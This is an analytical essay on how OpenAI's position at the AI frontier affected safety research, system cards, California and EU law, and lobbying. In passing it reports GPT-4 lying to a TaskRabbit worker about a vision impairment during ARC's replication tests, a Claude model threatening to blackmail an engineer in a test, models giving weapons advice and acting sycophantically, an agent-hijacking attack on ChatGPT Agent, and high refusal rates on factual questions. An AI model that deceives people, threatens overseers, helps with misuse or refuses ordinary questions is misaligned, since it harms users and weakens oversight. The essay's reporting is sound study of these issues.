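Christiano argues that researchers have to solve the simple problems before they can make much progress on the harder ones. He recalls that before 2017 most people he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. More ambitious proposals need the same components. One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. He doubted that RLHF had mattered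 much commercially by then, since imitating good answers works nearly as well, and he thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it.

One critic replied that RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT's success had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic added that in the year and a half before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory to set up its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. The critic argued that doing the work early for the sake of safety achieved nothing if others would have done it anyway, and did harm if they would not have.

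This dilemma is too simple. As Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and an early start on safety research may be worth some acceleration. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. Neither had much evidence, but even the higher guess is only a few months.

Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much RLHF improves on training a model to imitate good answers. Christiano pointed to two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold in 2022, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and called the difference between them modest. The critic countered with the erratic chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine Bing in early 2023, supposedly without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess, and another commenter blamed the chatbot's behaviour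 on poor training.

OpenAI's own experiment is more informative than either example. Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That looks like more than a modest gain. They also reported that RLHF did more for customers than making the model a hundred times larger, and recommended it as the more cost-effective investment. So the critics seem right that RLHF had commercial value. It is harder to say whether ChatGPT would have failed without it, because ChatGPT was also free, had a convenient chat window, and was the first capable language model many people had tried.

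Commercial value also explains why RLHF lasted. A developer that wants customers will use it whether or not it worries about AI risk, so OpenAI did not need much authority to get it adopted, and its spread does not show that OpenAI persuaded anyone to take safety more seriously.

Christiano conceded to the sceptics that he had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was off by about a factor of 100. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF had to wait for stronger models, so researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime. This supports OpenAI's claim that some safety work is only possible with very capable models, but it doesn't follow that safety researchers had to build those models themselves.

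### Weak models supervising strong ones

RLHF relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to check properly whether the code is safe to run. Researchers cannot yet study people supervising an AI far more capable than they are, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a weak model supervising a strong one as a substitute. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged computing power for work on controlling superhuman AI.

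The researchers train a small model on a task with the correct answers, then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They train a much larger model on those flawed labels, and another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see the best it can do. They then measure how much of the gap between the small model's score and that best score the large model closes when trained on the flawed labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 90% with correct answers and 75% with flawed labels, it has closed half of the gap.

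The large model did better than its teacher in almost every case, even though it could have simply copied the teacher's mistakes. The researchers attribute this to what a strong model has already learned about the task in earlier training, which the labels only have to bring out. The size of the improvement varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on the weak labels | With the best additional methods |
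| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | More, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly 10% | 30–40%, with some help from the correct answers |

Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, improved its performance on the language questions. With this method, GPT-4 reached about the level of GPT-3.5 when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess, but no method worked on every kind of task.

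The third task had the worst results, and it is the closest to RLHF because it is what a reward model does. Even the best figure for that task overstates how well the method would work on a superhuman system, because the researchers found the ideal moment to stop training by checking against correct answers, which would not exist for such a system. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the simple form of RLHF, the safety method that the company had done most to spread, will probably work poorly on superhuman models, where it would be most needed.

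There are two further reasons to doubt that the better results would carry over to a superhuman system. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, including discussions of questions like those in the tests, whereas a superhuman system's most important knowledge may not appear in any text. Such a system will also have been trained extensively to predict what people say, so it may copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

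Of OpenAI's alignment research, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" looks the most likely to have needed a frontier model. The researchers used a family of models that shared GPT-4's design, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. No university had a comparable set of models. But the paper lists as an advantage that the experiment works with any pair of weak and strong models and doesn't require expensive ones. One of its tests used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer vision model. The team also published its code.

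Anyone could use the method, but frontier access gave OpenAI better evidence about the problem. Its wide range of models let it see how the results change with scale. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it on chess. They were also less likely to repeat their teachers' errors, which is encouraging. A researcher with a few small models might have seen only one of these trends, or none. The most worrying result came from the third task, for which OpenAI used ChatGPT preference data that outsiders did not have.

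Other researchers have used Burns and colleagues' work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a mathematical account and tests it on language models and small neural networks. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the weak teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse. Burns and colleagues had seen this decline in their own experiments, where a student far stronger than its teacher often improved at first and then got worse before it had gone through the labels once.

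OpenAI influenced AI safety by changing what some researchers work on, but a good research question can come from outside the frontier developers too. There is less reason to think that OpenAI has changed how developers train the models they sell. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

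In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Anthropic's Claude acted as an auditor and held more than a thousand long conversations with each model in invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations.

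They found none of the models badly misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, were much more willing to help with misuse. They gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some came to encourage users who seemed to be delusional.

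OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier than o3 to trick into ignoring their safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but also made more things up. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

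OpenAI's standing probably helped here. Anthropic had reason to want its tests tried on widely used models from a serious competitor, and a small company's models would have been less interesting. But neither company needed to be ahead of its rivals to do the work. Both used public APIs that any customer can pay for, with some safety filters relaxed, and an independent group with the same permission could have done most of it. OpenAI wrote that the American and British government testing institutes are especially valuable for this kind of work.

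The permission did not allow Anthropic to use the tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI and other leading developers broadly agree that this reasoning should stay readable so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

There is little evidence that either company did anything differently because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. Before the results came out, it had released GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic and harder to misuse. The exercise may have helped outsiders more. Bowman and colleagues note that Anthropic was releasing several of its testing tools for other developers and independent researchers. That benefit came from OpenAI's rival, and anyone who can pay for access to a model can now run such tests.

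The cooperation was fragile too. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. RLHF had spread without any such agreement, because nobody needed OpenAI's permission to use the method once OpenAI had published it.

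## System cards, from voluntary practice to legal duty

Anthropic and OpenAI published what they found in each other's models, but most people learn about a model's risks only from the company that built it. They usually learn from a system card, a report released with the model that describes the risks the developer tested for and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's rivals now publish similar reports, and California requires them from large developers. OpenAI was only partly responsible for starting this practice. If it had been fully responsible, this would be the best example so far of a voluntary practice becoming a rule.

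### What GPT-4's card contained

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety research and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports the results. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to healthcare, took part in red-teaming, or deliberately looking for ways to make a system do harm. Those who worked on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the testers couldn't get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemistry literature and ordering compounds, and used it to find alternatives to a leukaemia drug that were on sale. The supplier required a university or laboratory address to order one, but the compound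 arrived at the tester's home. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI warned that the same steps might work for a dangerous compound.

Much of the card compares two versions of the model. GPT-4-early had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch was the version OpenAI released. When a tester asked for a Twitter profile for a white nationalist, GPT-4-early wrote three and GPT-4-launch declined. OpenAI admitted it picked such examples by hand, so they show the kinds of harm but not how often they occurred. The card's main measurements instead compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often, and on a standard set of prompts it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Those are big improvements, but GPT-4 was also a better model, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

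OpenAI also gave GPT-4 early to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Its researchers put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and getting people to do small jobs through the website TaskRabbit. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

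ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on such tasks), and it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for this.

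The card has an unusually frank passage on the AI race. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the launch would affect competition, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each make the race accelerate less. A footnote to the passage quotes the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. OpenAI did not wait the six months. It deserves some credit for publishing a forecast that counted against its own decision, but the forecast is also evidence that OpenAI knew its place at the frontier had downsides for everyone else.

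OpenAI was much less open about how it had built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and described its training data. Two months after GPT-4's release, Google withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model, though it had published the size of the first PaLM a year earlier. Google had its own commercial reasons and may not have been following OpenAI. Still, other developers could take GPT-4 as a precedent for disclosing less about how they built their models, as well as for disclosing more about risk.

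### Where the form came from

In the first footnote of its GPT-4 card, OpenAI credits earlier "model cards and system cards". Researchers, most of them at Google, had proposed model cards more than four years before, and their idea didn't depend on having a powerful model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) recommended that developers publish a short document with each model, covering its intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. For example, a face-recognition model might be accurate on average but poor at recognising older women, and a buyer who saw only the average wouldn't know. The researchers hoped that buyers could use the cards to compare models and that policymakers could use them to work out what to ask.

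Meta used the name "system card" before OpenAI did, in February 2022, for a document explaining how Instagram ranks posts. A system in this sense includes the model and the filters, usage rules and monitoring around it.

OpenAI adopted the form early, publishing brief model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, in April 2022, a longer document on the risks and limitations of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The later documents also reflect earlier testing. Scholars had studied GPT-3 for bias while some companies were already using it commercially. In a press article collected by the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said that perhaps this should change for future models. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI brought in outside experts before it opened the preview. It also conceded that even a harmless preview might lead others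 to invest more in the technology.

With GPT-4's card, OpenAI added a broad search, with outside help, for dangerous capabilities in a model that millions of people would soon use. Most developers did far less. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, by then the main website for sharing models, found that people usually filled in the training section but often skipped the sections on limitations and evaluation.

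### Copying or parallel invention

Anthropic published its first comparable report in July 2023, with Claude 2. It called the report a model card and cited the Google researchers' paper for the idea. ARC had tested an earlier Claude in the same months as GPT-4, so Anthropic was having outsiders look for dangerous capabilities before it could have read OpenAI's card. The two companies seem to have adopted this practice at about the same time, which isn't surprising, since several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI.

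Google included a model card in its PaLM paper in April 2022, and Meta included one in its OPT-175B paper a month later, so both companies had the basic form of a system card before GPT-4. They later reported more on safety, Meta with Llama 2 in July 2023 and Google with Gemini that December. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but also with growing pressure from governments, which began asking about dangerous capabilities in 2023 because ChatGPT had made AI a political subject.

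There is better evidence that OpenAI spread the name and helped raise expectations. Anthropic switched from "model card" to "system card" in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July without any safety report, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible and complained about the missing card. An Anthropic researcher made a similar complaint. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release, though it never said that criticism was the reason. By then, a developer that skipped the card could expect its competitors' staff to criticize it.

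So these reports probably became longer and more common sooner because of OpenAI. It's much less likely that they depended on OpenAI, because the form came from Google, the name came from Meta, and Anthropic was doing similar tests at the time. Being at the frontier did matter, because ARC needed a very capable model to test and only a few companies had one.

### Late cards, a missing card and less time for testing

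For a while, OpenAI's system cards grew more thorough. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes work in 2024 with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. It also reports the results of tests under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted after GPT-4. In early 2025, however, OpenAI broke with its own practice several times.

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to customers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on 25 February. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done its safety tests and reviews before the launch, but outsiders could not see the results for three weeks. They included OpenAI's important warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

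In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson said it wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. In May, OpenAI put some safety results for it on a new web page. When Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 that summer, however, it found that a model can be dangerous without being the company's best.

The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Former staff also worried that OpenAI was testing earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released, one of the problems that had limited ARC's work in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient, that the versions it tested were practically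 identical to the released ones, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Faster testing isn't always worse, because a program can try thousands of prompts in the time an expert needs for a few dozen. But automated testing mostly finds failures that somebody already knew to look for, and the tester's story about GPT-4 suggests that people need time to find the others. The Financial Times reported that competition caused the hurry. If so, being at the frontier was putting pressure on the practice that OpenAI had used its position to promote.

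Google had a similar lapse. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Both companies had committed to reporting on their models' risks, and neither faced a penalty for being late.

### California writes the card into law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) recounts. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its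 intended uses.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer can meet the duty by publishing the information in "a system card or model card".

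The legislators therefore wrote the industry's own document into the law without naming OpenAI. The fullest account of their reasoning is *SB 53*, an analysis prepared for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It traces the bill to an earlier one that Newsom vetoed, to the European Union's AI Act, and to a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice. It notes that companies usually disclose risks in model cards, but says these "vary widely in detail and depth". It does not present OpenAI as an example to follow.

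The committee's analysis does cite OpenAI's card as evidence of danger. A passage on loss of control refers to the card's TaskRabbit episode, alongside the card for Anthropic's Claude 4, which describes a model threatening to blackmail an engineer in a test. According to the analysis, GPT-4 had tried to hire someone "in order to evade a CAPTCHA puzzle". The analysis leaves out that hiring people through TaskRabbit was one of the tasks ARC had set. The episode was stronger evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of what it would do unprompted, but legislators still remembered it two and a half years later.

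The experts' report had a more direct effect on the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency, and listed testing before release among the areas where the public knew too little. The lead writers worked at Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, neither of which has a frontier model.

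They too relied on what developers had disclosed. *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says the evidence on biological and other weapons had grown even since the first draft in March 2025. It quotes OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, which repeats the warning from the delayed Deep Research card. Only a frontier developer could report this about its unreleased models. The warning is probably OpenAI's clearest contribution to SB 53, though Anthropic's cards supplied similar evidence and might have been enough without it.

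The law would have changed some of OpenAI's earlier conduct. Today, a large developer would break the law if it released a new frontier model three weeks before its card. It also could not skip the card just because it had a better model, since the amount of compute determines which models count as frontier models. But OpenAI doesn't have to publish how much compute it used, so outsiders might struggle to tell whether a model like GPT-4.1 was covered. The law also would not have forced OpenAI to reveal what it withheld about GPT-4, because the required report doesn't include a model's size, training data or training method.

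Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

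### The European model report

The European Union asks for a similar document. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced those risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the EU wants disclosure mainly to regulators, rather than to the public as in California. Regulators can see things that a company would never publish, but outside researchers can't check the company's reasoning.

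Under the chapter, companies should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. OpenAI and Meta had already made much the same shift in their cards, from models to systems, but the chapter doesn't name OpenAI as its source. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting.

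The connection to OpenAI is clearer in one part of the model report, the specification of how a company intends its model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from a British research organisation, says the code "formalizes this practice", citing OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as examples. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, a year after Anthropic published its first constitution, so Anthropic has at least as good a claim to the credit.

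Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was to start a year later. It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will use that power.

### How much the reports now disclose

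The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and the models' effects, much more than a system card covers. The average score fell markedly from the year before, to 40 in December 2025, according to the Stanford Report (2025). Some of that fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies.

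*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney the lowest, 14. The large frontier developers were in the middle. The paper suggests that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI got no points for basic information about their models.

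This counts against the idea that a frontier developer leads others towards openness. IBM doesn't compete for the most capable model, so it has fewer secrets to protect. But the index is weak evidence of how good a company's safety tests are. A company could fully disclose its energy use and data sources without ever checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that at least the slower companies were responding to the law, after other companies' example alone had not been enough.

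The 2026 system cards are the first that SB 53 covers. Large developers must now summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how outsiders were involved in them. OpenAI did this voluntarily for GPT-4, while some of its competitors did not do it at all. The cards also report more about what models might do on their own. In 2023, GPT-4's card included little on that subject beyond ARC's preliminary experiments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was praising Anthropic for solid tests of whether its models can carry out AI research autonomously or scheme against the people supervising them.

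The same index found that the frameworks behind these tests sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. A card may therefore show that a model did worryingly well on a test, but not what score would have stopped the release or who had the authority to stop it.

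## Access to lawmakers and what OpenAI asked of them

California's law doesn't let anyone outside a company stop it from releasing a model, even if the system card shows that the model is dangerous. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a federal agency should have the power to stop a release like that. Congress had still not created such an agency by the end of 2026, although OpenAI has rarely had trouble getting lawmakers in Washington to listen. OpenAI has also used its access to ask for weaker rules, so the legal changes it seeks wouldn't always make AI safer.

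### What Altman asked for in 2023

Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the testimony and a transcript.

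The senators were friendly. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new system, and Altman said he loved his current job. Senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of an agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

It's hard to tell how much of this welcome came from having the best model, because OpenAI also had the most famous chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He was impressed by a tool that anyone could use. The other two witnesses were an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry who also called for a new agency. Neither had a frontier model, so a witness didn't need one to be invited, though Altman got most of the headlines.

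Being at the frontier probably mattered more at the White House. On 4 May, Vice-President Kamala Harris had met Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic had few users at the time and no product nearly as well known as ChatGPT. The administration seems to have invited it because of the models it could build.

This access had little effect on legislation. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan for a licensing body in September 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

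### The July 2023 commitments

The White House made more progress by asking companies for voluntary promises. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies agreed to eight commitments, and OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in full.

| Commitment | What OpenAI was already doing | What was new |
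| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | Outside experts and ARC had tested GPT-4 | Little |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | It had no permanent forum for this | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later |
| Protect unreleased weights | It kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private | A programme against insider threats, which outsiders could hardly check |
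| Reward people who report weaknesses | It had paid for reports of security bugs since April, but not for ways to make a model misbehave | Perhaps nothing, since adding AI systems to an existing bug programme was enough |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | It put a small coloured mark on DALL·E 2 images, which users could crop out | Sturdier marks and a tool to recognise them |
| Publish reports on new models | It had published GPT-4's system card | Little |
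| Study risks to society | It had researchers working on bias and misuse | Little that anyone could measure |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | This was already part of its mission | Little, and it isn't a safety measure |

The commitment to mark AI-generated content did not cover text, which was OpenAI's main product. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-written text because it was too inaccurate.

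OpenAI's earlier work may have influenced the list. The White House asked companies to look for biological and cyber risks and for models that could "self-replicate", and GPT-4's system card had covered all of these. Anthropic had been running similar tests, so it could have suggested the same things. If the two companies' practices became the standard that Amazon and Meta agreed to, they affected policy. That influence required being at the frontier but not leading it, since Anthropic wasn't in the lead.

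The commitments were also narrower than they looked. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind OpenAI could therefore release a new model without having to report on it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House applied the commitments to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes this change and scores the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half.

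The commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Government testing before release

OpenAI's access to lawmakers had a more concrete result when the company let governments test its models. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models. But in April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

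In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in December, OpenAI's o1. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best of the older models tested solved 35%. The institutes published their results about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. They did not decide whether o1 was safe enough to release, and they had no power to stop the release.

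The agreements stayed in place after the change of administration. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and competitiveness, but CAISI kept testing OpenAI's products. That summer it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The company says it fixed them within one business day of hearing about the attack. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

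Government testing had a clear effect on safety, since the testers found problems that OpenAI had missed or misjudged and OpenAI fixed them. A company far behind the frontier would have got less attention from the testers, but Anthropic had the same agreement, so OpenAI's lead doesn't explain the effect. The influence also went mostly from governments to OpenAI, though OpenAI helped make it normal for developers to let government testers in.

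The arrangement remains voluntary. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI said it had been among the first companies to sign with both institutes, and it asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. That would make testing compulsory, but it would be much weaker than the licence Altman proposed in 2023 unless models that failed also had to be withheld from release.

### Lobbying on the European AI Act

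*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published a month after Altman's testimony, showed that OpenAI had asked for something rather different in Brussels. Perrigo used freedom of information requests to obtain records of the company's dealings with the European Commission, including a seven-page paper from September 2022.

The draft AI Act put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as human oversight and traceability. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have counted a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work, arguing that another part of the Act, which required companies to label such content, would be enough. It wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. It also asked to be allowed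 to change a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and there is a good safety argument for that.

OpenAI got much of this in the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to have them become a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that its comments drew on its experience deploying GPT-3, and that it supported the EU's aim of ensuring that people build and use AI safely.

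The records show that OpenAI asked for these changes and that lawmakers made them, but not that the request was the reason. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same general approach, and both had far more experience in Brussels. OpenAI wrote its paper two months before ChatGPT came out, when few politicians had heard of the company, so any influence it had didn't come from the fame Altman had by the time he went to the Senate.

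It's also unclear whether the change made people less safe. The strict category was designed for uses such as screening job applicants, and many of its rules fit a general chatbot badly. The Parliament's text created a separate category, which OpenAI supported, for the large models that other products build on. This category had lighter duties, such as risk assessment. The final Act of 2024 added heavier duties for the most capable of these models, which address catastrophic risk more directly than the strict category would have.

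Altman, less diplomatically, told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI says it was later the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice.

### From SB 1047 to federal pre-emption

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that contained part of what Altman had asked the Senate for. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire independent auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster.

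On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, to oppose it. Kwon said the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that the federal government should make rules about national security, because one set of rules would serve the country better than fifty. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California wherever it was based, and that Congress was not acting.

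Anthropic took a different position. In July it asked for changes, including dropping penalties that applied before any harm occurred, and the legislature made many of them. On the day Kwon wrote his letter, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Anthropic faced much the same costs from the bill as OpenAI, so being at the frontier didn't determine how a company responded.

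Newsom vetoed the bill in September. It's hard to give OpenAI much credit or blame, because Google, Meta, many investors and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a high-risk setting. He explicitly rejected the argument, close to OpenAI's main one, that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

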